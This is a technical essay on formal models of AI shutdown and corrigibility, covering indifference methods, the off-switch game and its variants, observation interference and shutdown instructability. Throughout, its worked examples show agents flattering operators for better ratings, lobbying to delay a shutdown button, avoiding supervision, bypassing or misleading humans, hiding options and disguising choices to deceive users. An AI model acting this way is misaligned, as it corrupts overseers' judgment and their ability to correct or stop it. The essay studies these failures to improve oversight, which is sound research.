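Theorem 4 was designed for the case in the third row, where the agent could gain nothing from flattery except a lower chance of a button press, and it won't give up anything for that. In the last row, the agent values the two kinds of report equally, so the theorem does not determine which one it writes.

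In the second row, the operator is worse off in a way that neither method accounts for. She would have found a serious fault in 50% of cases, but now she acts on one in only 10%. In the other 40%, the faulty system keeps running because she has stopped checking. The agent was not trying to cause this, and would have flattered her just as readily if flattery had made her more likely to press the button.

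Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), has terms for this difference. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can gain utility by influencing that thing. An impact incentive is any tendency to influence it, including as a side effect of pursuing something else. *Human Control* reports that indifference methods provably remove the instrumental control incentive over the shutdown instruction, but the impact incentive remains. In the example, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the operator's opinion because that opinion determines her rating, and the change in the chance of a button press is a side effect.

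Designers could try to make the agent indifferent to its operator's opinion as well as to the button. *Human Control* suggests that indifference methods might help to discourage lying, and an agent that ignored every benefit it gained through its operator's opinion would have no reason to flatter her for a better rating. But the designers would need to represent her opinion in the model and find every way the agent could benefit from flattery. An agent that could also save computing time by flattering her instead of testing its own work would still flatter her.

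Indifference to the operator's beliefs would have another drawback, because the agent would gain nothing from correcting her false beliefs. *Human Control* criticizes causal indifference, as it stands, for giving the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. The anti-manipulation clause does not require the agent to volunteer information, but an operator who isn't told about a fault may be as unlikely to press the button as one who is lied to about it.

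### A counterexample to both methods

Carey and Everitt give an example with the same structure in an appendix to *Human Control*. An AI system first decides whether to manipulate its operator and later decides whether to shut down. The operator wants it to shut down half the time. Without manipulation, the operator asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. After manipulation, an operator who wants shutdown may fail to ask for it, depending on an independent coin toss.

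The system's payoffs depend on whether the operator asks:

- If they don't ask, the system receives 1 for continuing to run, plus a bonus, γ, if it has manipulated them.
- If they do ask, it loses an amount, β, by continuing to run, and receives 0 for shutting down.

Both γ and β are greater than zero. Utility indifference makes the system choose its first action as if no request will come. Manipulating is then worth 1 + γ and leaving the operator alone is worth 1, so the system manipulates. Causal indifference adds two payoffs, one for when something outside the model prevents the request and one for when something outside the model forces it. A system that obeys requests gets (1 + γ) + 0 if it manipulates and 1 + 0 if it doesn't, so it manipulates under both methods, even if γ is only 0.01.

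The operator loses 4 units of utility whenever the system runs when they wanted it off. Under manipulation, this happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for an expected loss of 1. Carey and Everitt report that the operator's total expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 the operator would get if the system always shut down.

The printed formulas do not quite match this account. The formula for the operator's request reverses the effect of manipulation described in the text. The formula for the operator's utility gives −1 when the system runs with the operator's approval, so the operator would do best to shut it down every time, which can't be the intention. Changing that payoff to 1.5 reproduces the reported total, since 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25. Without manipulation, the operator would get 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The misprints don't affect the system's choice, which depends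 only on γ.

The example includes an unexplained bonus for manipulation. It is still a valid counterexample, because one possible failure is enough to disprove a guarantee. It doesn't show how often real tasks reward manipulation, but ratings, sales and time spent in conversation are all plausible sources of such a bonus. The main text of *Human Control* uses a chatbot trained to keep people talking as its running example.

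Carey and Everitt also prove that each method can succeed under certain conditions. The most important condition, which they call a bridging assumption, is that the human stays vigilant under any plan that is best by the method's own standard. A vigilant human still asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would do expected harm. This assumption is false for the flattering report. A designer who wanted to rely on either proof would first have to show that the task never rewards impairing the operator's judgment, and neither method helps to show this.

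### Interruptions, amendments and lobbying

The models so far give the agent a complete picture of its situation. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) instead applied indifference to agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose operators stop a delivery robot whenever it turns down a busy street. If the robot counts the interrupted trips as ordinary experience, it may learn that the street brings little reward and start avoiding it, or learn to avoid the people who stop it. A safely interruptible agent eventually learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already has this property under suitable conditions, and that another, Sarsa, needs a small change to have it.

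The guarantee therefore covers how interruptions affect learning, not what the operators believe or why they interrupt. If the robot got more reward by showing them a misleading map, it would learn to show them the map as part of learning what is best without interruptions. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the method works only in settings whose description leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. An agent couldn't plan to prevent signals it couldn't represent, but a more capable system would probably know about them.

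Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* returns to agents that know a great deal. It starts from the five desiderata of 2015 and replaces the three-step model with a simulated factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the factory can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button, after which each new petrol car is worth −2. Instead of ten petrol cars, the agent can build nine in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

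If each round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent gives up one car, worth 2, for a delay worth about 6. A full step's delay is worth 10 because the agent builds ten petrol cars, worth 20 in total, instead of ten electric cars, worth 10. The simulated agent therefore lobbied in nearly every step until the press came. When Holtman raised the value of an electric car after the press to 2, the lobbying stopped, and at 2.5 the agent lobbied for an earlier press. In Holtman's safety layer, as in Armstrong's method, the agent computes the balancing payment itself when the press comes, so people can't be lobbied over its size. The layer also fixes the weakness described in Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper, an agent's unwillingness to use any resources to preserve its own shutdown behaviour.

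The factory example explicitly includes influence over people, since lobbying works on their political process. But the model represents that influence only as the number of time steps by which it shifts the button press. An honest leaflet and a smear campaign that have the same effect are therefore the same action in the model, and the safety layer removes only the agent's motive to use either one to shift the button press.

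Holtman discusses manipulation more directly in connection with another design, an agent that learns from people's feedback and lets them amend earlier instructions. This agent accepts correction but has "an emergent incentive to manipulate the humans" into amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score. The danger is greatest if an amendment can make the agent less willing to accept further ones. Holtman offers the safety layer as an emergency stop for such agents. The agent would gain nothing by influencing the stop itself, but someone would still have to notice that the amendments had gone wrong, and the people it had talked into making them would be badly placed to notice.

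### The 2025 corrigibility transformation

Hudson extends the approach from shutdown to any change of goal, treating shutdown as replacing the agent's goal with that of shutting down immediately. The corrigibility transformation takes an existing goal and, in three steps, produces a version that accepts changes.

1. The agent gets an extra choice with every action, to accept or reject any update to its goal that arrives through proper channels. Rejecting is free.
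2. The designers, or a trained estimator, work out how much each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent rejected all updates. Because rejecting is free, paying to block them is a waste.
3. The new goal rewards each action by that amount whether the agent accepts or rejects updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

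Suppose an action is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch first reduces that by 1, and accepting updates adds a bonus of 0.1. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it gets 10.1 by accepting updates and 10 by rejecting them. If it unplugs the switch, it gets 9.1 by accepting updates and 9 by rejecting them. The highest total is 10.1, so the agent leaves the switch alone and accepts updates.

Hudson recognises that an agent might influence the people who decide on updates, and warns in the introduction that a goal without this property can give an agent reason to hide information that would lead people to change the goal. One of the two experiments tests something close to this. A simulated agent earns reward by picking ripe or unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, there is a 90% chance of an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. An ordinary agent that could reject updates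 picked supervised fruit freely and rejected the updates. An agent that had to accept updates learned to hide its mistakes by avoiding supervised fruit. In the environment with the most fruit, it picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit on average, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agent.

The transformed agent ignored whether fruit was supervised, and it accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was. This suggests that the transformation can remove a learned habit of evading oversight, at least in a small grid where evasion has a drawback. The supervisor is only a fixed probability attached to some of the fruit, so the agent could avoid being seen but had nobody to mislead.

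The result would be less secure if the agent could prevent updates without losing anything. Hudson notes in a footnote that the method doesn't strictly discourage this, and concludes that designers should make sure the agent loses something by disrupting the channels for updates. That is good advice for a cable or a switch, but it is harder to follow when the channel includes a person's judgment, because a reassuring lie can take as little effort as the truth.

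An agent has a reason to manipulate if doing so helps with its task. In the invented example, the transformation gives 10.1 for the plain report and 12.1 for the flattering one, with updates accepted in both cases. The agent therefore flatters its operator, though it would accept any correction she sent. Its goal is still corrigible by Hudson's definition, which requires only that the best actions stay the same if one imagines that proper updates never change the goal. The goal meets this requirement because flattery is best in both cases.

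Hudson compares the transformation with the conditions in *Human Control* and says that it covers only obedience to a shutdown request. It leaves keeping the human informed, and making sure that shutdown does no harm, to the goal that the designers transform. This division has some merit, because a method that works for any goal can't also settle what every goal should contain, and a designer who objects to flattery can write a goal that penalises it. In the example, subtracting 3 from the value of a flattering report would be enough to make the agent write a plain one.

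This returns the anti-manipulation clause to the normal utility function, where Soares and colleagues thought a penalty would fail. Their argument is weaker here because the transformed agent no longer wants to protect its goal, so it has one less reason to look for gaps in the definition of flattery. But it would still gain a better rating from any flattery the definition misses. The operator could close such a gap with an update, and the agent would accept it, but she would first have to notice the flattery.

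## The off-switch game: honesty assumed, then hidden information added

Indifference methods give an agent no reason to want its operator's opinion. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tried to supply one. In its model, a robot tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is, so her decision to switch it off gives it information it needs.

### Three moves

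The robot is considering a single act, which is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative. She knows its value but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. The payoff is U.
- Tell her what it would like to do and wait. If she lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.
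- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. This makes the game a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and an AI system share a goal that only the human knows. Later authors usually call such models assistance games.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, the human allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot waits.

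The paper's first theorem generalises this to any probabilities, provided the human is rational, meaning she allows the act exactly when U is not negative. Waiting gives the same result as acting at once when the act is beneficial, and 0 instead of a loss when it is harmful. Switching off always gives 0, so waiting does better when the act is beneficial and equally well when it is harmful. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the act could turn out either way. Even a robot that was 99% sure the act was beneficial would wait, because waiting would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

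The argument fails if her choice does not depend on U. If she allowed the act with a fixed probability, waiting would be worth that probability times 2, which is never more than 2. "The Off-Switch Game" compares this case to the indifference results of Soares and colleagues, whose model represents the programmers only as a probability of pressing the button. The off-switch game improves on that model by including a human whose choice gives information about U.

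### The honest announcement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the game as a stand-in for more complex scenarios that might include "many humans, many machines, complex interactions over time, communication, deception, physical coercion". They expected their main lesson, that an agent should be uncertain about the quality of its actions, to hold in those scenarios too. But the game leaves out deception where it would matter most, because the robot cannot announce one act and perform another. If it waits, it tells the human which act it has in mind and, if she agrees, performs that act "as promised".

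The rules also protect her judgment. In the paper, the probability that she allows the act depends only on U. Suppose the robot proposes to delete a folder containing the only copy of her thesis and describes this as freeing up disk space. A real person might agree, but the rational human in the game refuses because the act's true value is negative and the robot's description has no effect on her choice.

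The model does cover one form of manipulation. The authors use the first move to represent every action that prevents the human from switching the robot off, "by whatever means", so talking her out of pressing the switch would count as the same move as cutting its wires. The theorem shows that a robot unsure of her wishes has no incentive to do either if she is rational. It doesn't cover a robot that lets her use the switch but misleads her about what she is approving.

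### What a lie would cost the robot

There is good reason to think this omission is harmless. If the robot had a fourth move, a false report that makes her approve the act whether it is good or bad, the act would always go ahead. The lie would therefore be worth 2, while an honest announcement is worth 6. Lying is worse for the robot because it could not use her knowledge of U, which it needs for its own goal.

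Like a well-chosen shutdown reward, this defence needs no definition of deception. Any influence that makes the human's choice a less reliable guide to the act's true value also makes that choice less useful to the robot, whether the influence is a lie, selective truth or flattery. Unlike the agent that flattered its operator for a better rating, a robot that shares the human's payoff would treat the rating only as evidence of what she wants, and flattery would make that evidence less reliable.

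*AssistanceZero* (2025), which develops ways to solve assistance games at a larger scale, argues that they could remove incentives for deception found in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's judgments of its output. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, makes the weaker claim that the approach helps "to some degree" with avoiding deception. It adds that the simplest form of the approach does not deal with technology that changes what users want.

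The off-switch game fixes U before the robot moves, but a problem arises if the robot can change the human's preferences. If it could persuade her to like the act in every case, and it counted her new preference, persuasion would be worth 10 and honest waiting 6. If it counted her original preference, persuasion would be worth 2. The shared payoff discourages such manipulation only if someone has already specified which of her preferences it represents. *TASRA* notes that some users might endorse having an AI system change their core values and that others might be horrified.

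The defence also leaves open whose payoff the robot shares. The "human" in the game could be one person or, as the authors suggest, the whole human race, but in practice a few people would hold the switch on behalf of many. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that is sure its goal is to raise the total welfare of a population. If manipulating its overseers harms only them, the total hardly changes. With ten overseers and ten million people, the harm falls on one person in a million. Clark remarks that the 2015 requirement not to manipulate or deceive was "asserted rather than priced", and tries to work out how heavily a goal of this kind would penalise breaking it.

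Clark's result assumes that the agent expects no benefit from correction. An agent that is unsure of its goal does expect a benefit, and Clark accepts that it would prefer to defer if its beliefs were accurate and its overseers rational. The result also fails for goals that forbid manipulation or give weight to everyone's interest in honest oversight. The distinction *The Veto Variable* draws between trust and capture is more widely useful. Both make overseers less likely to intervene. Overseers who trust a system still have a clear view of it and the power to stop it, whereas a system captures its overseers by degrading their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. This distinction doesn't arise in the off-switch game because the human always has a clear view.

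### When the human is the worse judge

Suppose now that she judges the act correctly with probability p, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × p − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − p) = 10p − 4.

| Chance that she judges correctly | Wait honestly | Bypass her, or mislead her into approving | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | Either |
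| 50% | 1 | 2 | Bypass or mislead |

If she is right less than 60% of the time, the robot does better by disabling the off switch or by telling her whatever will make her approve. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, this threshold equals the robot's own confidence that the act is good, so the robot should wait only for someone more likely to be right than it is. A robot that was 90% sure of its act would expect 8 from acting and 7.5 from consulting a human who was right 85% of the time, so it would bypass or mislead her.

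A robot in this position could also try to improve her judgment. If an honest explanation would raise her accuracy from 50% to 80%, explaining and then waiting would be worth 4, twice as much as misleading her. The incentive to mislead remains when she can't follow the explanation or doesn't believe it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch. Few people would object to leaving out the switch in that case, but in the game the robot decides whether to treat someone like the toddler based on its own estimate of her judgment, and a capable system might rate most adults' judgment as poor.

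The kind of mistake she makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows her accuracy to differ between good acts and bad ones. Acting at once beats waiting when the good she would wrongly block, weighted by its probability, exceeds the harm she would rightly prevent. (The published formula contains a slip, but the calculation behind it gives this condition.) In the example, if she stops every bad act but also blocks 80% of good ones, waiting is worth 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, so the robot bypasses her. If she approves every good act but misses 80% of bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8, so the robot waits. The robot therefore has a reason to soothe an overseer who is too suspicious. It has no reason to bypass one who is too trusting, even though her approval is a weak safeguard.

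Wängberg and colleagues model a human who errs as if she were a rational player with the opposite utility function. Whenever she would choose wrongly, her gain is therefore the robot's loss. They do this to simplify the calculation, but it also shows how much the shared interests of human and robot in the original game depend on her competence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had studied a milder kind of error, in which she makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and prove that

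incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance of a correction).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as its value to her rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as the robot grows less certain and as her choices follow the act's value more closely. Manipulating her would tend to flatten the slope, but the robot can't affect the slope in this model, so the theorem doesn't show when it would have an incentive to do so.

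In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a robot that learns from signals the human sends about her preferences. The robot never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

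Another limitation named in the 2016 paper is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. If it could learn U perfectly from her old emails, this would be worth 6 in the example, as much as waiting for a perfect judge and more than waiting for a fallible one. *Human Control* describes a case in which the source is the human herself, and a cooperative learner does best by manipulating her and then decoding her distorted answer.

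### A robot with the wrong prior

So far, the robot's beliefs have been reasonable, even when the human's judgment was poor. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey objects that programmers may give the robot the wrong reward function or the wrong prior (the probabilities it starts with). The shutdown button is supposed to help in that situation.

Carey's basic game offers a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe path's 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the risky path is worth −50. Those games contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and the other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected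 value is negative whatever strategy she uses.

Adding a shutdown command along the risky path changes nothing, because the robot infers from the command that the path is probably the one with the extreme value, which the faulty robot thinks is 54. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can recommend the safe path and then order a shutdown. A working robot earns 1 on the safe path, a faulty one shuts down for 0, and the expected value is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a route where the command doesn't work, it takes that route and the expected value is negative again.

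The robot in Carey's game can't lie, but the same reasoning applies to lying. A faulty robot aims at a different payoff from the human's, so it would gain by talking her out of a shutdown. A wrong prior has the same effect in the earlier example. Suppose the programmers have made the robot certain that its act is worth 10, when the true chance of that is still 0.6. It would value honest waiting for a human who is right 99% of the time at 9.9, and bypassing or deceiving her at 10. The defence based on a shared payoff therefore fails when the robot has the wrong payoff or prior, which is when the human most needs honest information.

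One proposed safeguard has the robot obey for a trial period while it checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps obeying. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It would predict the human's orders perfectly and then perform the bad action every time.

Carey wanted a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify. The system should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if other parts of the system were wrong. This seems sensible, and it would make the theorem's assumptions about the prior less important. But the module would protect only the switch, not the judgment of the person deciding whether to use it.

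### Hidden information on both sides

A rational human and a robot with correct beliefs may still know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the three moves but lets each player see only part of the situation.

In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

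| User's system | Run legacy code | Run modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's decision, she learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it would be worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it would be worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the user decides as before. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though she is perfectly rational and its only goal is to serve her interests.

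If the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has, it no longer gains by bypassing her. She would then run legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that there is a best policy in which the AI always defers if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing that the human doesn't.

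Garber and colleagues prove that when communication is possible but limited, giving the AI one more message can instead make it defer less. In their published example, always waiting ties with the policy they single out as best, but changing a few payoffs breaks the tie. Suppose the assistant sees which of three programs it has, the user sees which of four machines she has, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

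| User's machine | Run program X | Run program Y | Run program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −3 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without any messages, the assistant does best by always waiting for her approval. She approves only on machine 4, and the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. If the assistant can send one of two signals and always waits, two programs must share a signal, and the expected payoff is at most 37/12. If it instead runs Z without asking, it can use one signal for X and the other for Y, which raises the expected payoff to 38/12. The assistant therefore asks less often with two signals than with none. With three signals, it could identify every program, and always waiting would again be best, at 44/12.

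Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the assistant always waits when the user sees only the first digit of her version number, but sometimes acts alone when she sees the whole number. None of these assistants deceives anyone, and each time one bypasses the user, the shared payoff rises. Garber and colleagues point out that this payoff may leave out things people care about, such as keeping control. They also assume that both players follow the best joint plan, which real users may not know.

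Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when the operator doesn't take a request for approval as a warning. A warehouse robot sees that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Fetching an item quickly would be worth 430 on a sound shelf but −840 on this one. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 0.3, so she expects the fetch to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100. The robot foresees that she would say yes, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If they both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked, and the expected payoff would rise by 96.

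The accident happens partly because the robot in this model can only proceed or ask, and cannot abandon the plan. The need for credible warnings extends beyond this model. Tong shows that the operator can learn to take the requests seriously over repeated rounds, either because she sees the accidents or because the robot keeps asking, even though asking lowers its payoff, until she learns what a request means. The switch is then useful partly because she trusts the robot's signals, and a system that had misled her would have more difficulty warning her.

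Tong builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case but gives the AI a different reason to defer. The AI has learned that deferring is rewarded, so it need not be uncertain about what the human wants. In this version, the argument that lying would waste the human's knowledge applies only if the learned rewards reflect the value of that knowledge.

### Hiding things from people for their own good

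Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores the fact that the AI chose to consult her. Giving this user more information can lower the shared payoff, so an assistant that controlled what she saw might prefer to show her less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this possibility directly in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They define an action as interfering with observation if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information.

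In their main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, and she doesn't. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version she picks will work. The assistant interferes in every optimal pair of policies for this game.

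Emmons and colleagues prove that this need disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely. They think the problem still matters in practice, because reading messages takes effort and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other. They also prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

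The authors call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. That is true of a user who knows about the filter, but the best policy in the CUDA example also works on a user who takes the list at face value. She would believe that the missing versions were unavailable, and the assistant would have knowingly caused that false belief. On the traditional definition, this is deception if the assistant intends her to have the belief, even though the filtering helps her.

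A second example is harder to defend. A user is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics processors, watches which one she picks, and uses what it learns about her preferences when it later chooses a computer for her. Emmons and colleagues have in mind cases with so many decisions that asking her each time would be a burden. If she suspects nothing, she makes her choice believing in an option that doesn't exist. This is deception by the traditional definition, and it also counts as manipulation, because the assistant distorts her choice to get information from her.

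An assistant that shared its programmers' goals perfectly could still break the anti-manipulation clause, which has no exception for helpful deception. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that some definitions require the manipulator to benefit, but this test is hard to apply when the assistant and the user share a payoff. Helpful deception would count as manipulation if any increase in the assistant's reward is a benefit, but not if the assistant must gain at the user's expense.

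The paper's third reason for interference is human error. A user must choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which option is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. In the paper's model, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, she often errs when the difference is only 1, and her expected payoff is about 3.86. With the summary, she always acts on the average difference of 4, and her expected payoff rises to about 3.93, so the assistant withholds the manual.

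Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, some of which the assistant could hide from her. Each product had one feature that the user could see and one that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff. As its private information increased, the best strategy was to hide more products. When the user's choices were nearly random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, leaving her only one option.

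The authors suggest that designers could tell users when an assistant is interfering and let them override it. Disclosure would solve the problem with the list of software versions, since a user who knows about the filter has no false belief and can ask for the full list. But it would undo the disguised computer trick, which works only while the user believes the choice is real.

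## A 2023 definition that requires the human to stay able to judge

The assistants that hid software versions or disguised a computer were trying to help, but the payoff they shared with the user did not require them to leave her judgment alone. *Human Control* makes the human's decision a separate requirement. In it, Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility. A system has this property if the human asks for shutdown when she should, the system then shuts down, and shutting it down does no net harm. This is the clearest attempt to formalize part of the anti-manipulation clause.

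### A chatbot and its user

Carey and Everitt draw each shutdown problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. Every such diagram contains this chain, possibly with other variables along the way:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

- D1 is what the AI system does before the human decides whether to stop it.
- H is her request. H = 0 means that she asks for shutdown, and H = 1 that she doesn't.
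- D2 is the system's response.
- S = 0 means that the system and any sub-agents have shut down.
- U is the human's utility, which may differ from the system's own goal.

The diagram includes what the human wants, which the 2015 model leaves out. It lets the human respond to the system in any way, whereas the off-switch game's first theorem assumes a rational human. Because D2 is separate from S, the diagram can also represent a system that tries to obey but fails because it has already built sub-agents that ignore the command.

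In the paper's running example, the chatbot trained to keep people talking has a user who is equally likely to like or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. Without manipulation, she asks the chatbot to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation, but if it manipulates her, she asks it to stop exactly when she likes the conversation.

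| What the chatbot does | If she dislikes the conversation | If she likes it | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | She asks, it stops: 0 | She doesn't ask, it continues: 1 | 0.5 |
| Leaves her alone and always continues | She asks, it continues: −1 | She doesn't ask, it continues: 1 | 0 |
| Manipulates her and obeys | She doesn't ask, it continues: −1 | She asks, it stops: 0 | −0.5 |
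| Manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks | She doesn't ask, it stops: 0 | She asks, it continues: 1 | 0.5 |

Few real people would reverse their requests so consistently. But as with the operators who gave up and tossed a coin, the chance of a request stays at one half in every row, even though manipulation damages the connection between what she wants and what she asks for.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

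A system is obedient if

P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1.

The full definition requires that the system would certainly shut down if anything caused a request, even in situations where the human would not have made one. A weaker version requires only that it shut down whenever she actually asks. A system that would ignore a request but never receives one meets the weaker version but not the full one.

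The human is vigilant if, for anything she might know when she decides,

E[U given what she knows] < E[U with S = 0, given what she knows] implies H = 0.

A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever she can expect to do worse by letting the system continue than by stopping it. The system ensures vigilance if this holds with probability 1. She may ask more often than she needs to, so someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant however little she knows. Better information about what the system will do lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

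Vigilance isn't enough. When the chatbot doesn't manipulate its user but always continues, she asks it to stop at the right time and still gets −1. Obedience isn't enough either, because the chatbot that manipulates her does everything she says and she still loses 0.5 on average.

Even the two together leave a gap, because a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose one takes over a town's water supply and removes the manual controls. If it keeps running, its careless management will do harm worth 4. Stopping it would cut off the water, at a cost of 10. A vigilant operator doesn't ask for shutdown, since −4 is better than −10, and the town is worse off than if nobody had installed the system. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition they call caution:

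E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

The water system fails it, because its shutdown is worth −10.

A system that meets all three conditions is beneficial, which here means only that the human's expected utility is not negative. When stopping would be better than running, a vigilant human asks the system to stop and an obedient system does, so she gets the value of shutdown. In all other cases, running is at least as good as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, and caution ensures that the expected utility of shutdown is not negative.

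### Manipulating the human and decoding her answer

The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks gives her 0.5, the same as the honest one. Carey and Everitt call such a system shutdown aligned because it shuts down whenever shutdown is needed, whether or not she asks. Shutdown alignment is appealing in practice because no one has to supervise the system constantly. Together with caution, it also guarantees that the system is beneficial.

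Oddly, the formula for vigilance doesn't count against this chatbot. When the user dislikes the conversation and fails to ask, the chatbot stops anyway, so she loses nothing by her silence and the formula treats her as vigilant. The chatbot fails because it is disobedient. Vigilance therefore rules out this manipulation only in combination with obedience: a system that must do what she asks can't make up for having corrupted her request. (It could still manipulate her and then shut down every time, which would satisfy all three conditions and do her no harm in the model.)

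An example in the paper's appendix gives a reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even though both are worth 0.5. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown, job 1 or job 2. Doing the job she wants is worth 1, doing any job she doesn't want is worth −1, and shutting down is worth 0. The system shares her utility, as in the off-switch game, but has to find out what she wants. If it asks honestly and does as she says, the expected utility is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2/3.

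The system can also manipulate her first, which adds a bonus whenever it then does a job. After the manipulation, she says "job 1" when she wants a shutdown, "job 2" when she wants job 1, and "shutdown" when she wants job 2. A system that knows this can work out what she really wants from her answer, do it and collect any bonus, for a score of a little more than 2/3.

Now suppose the system is wrong about her, and manipulation moves her answer two places instead of one.

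| What she wants | What she says | What the system infers | Result before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Job 2 | Job 1 | −1 |
| Job 1 | Shutdown | Job 2 | −1 |
| Job 2 | Job 1 | Shutdown | 0 |

The average is −2/3, which is worse than never running the system. The honest policy earns 2/3 with either operator because it doesn't depend on a theory of how manipulation distorts her answers.

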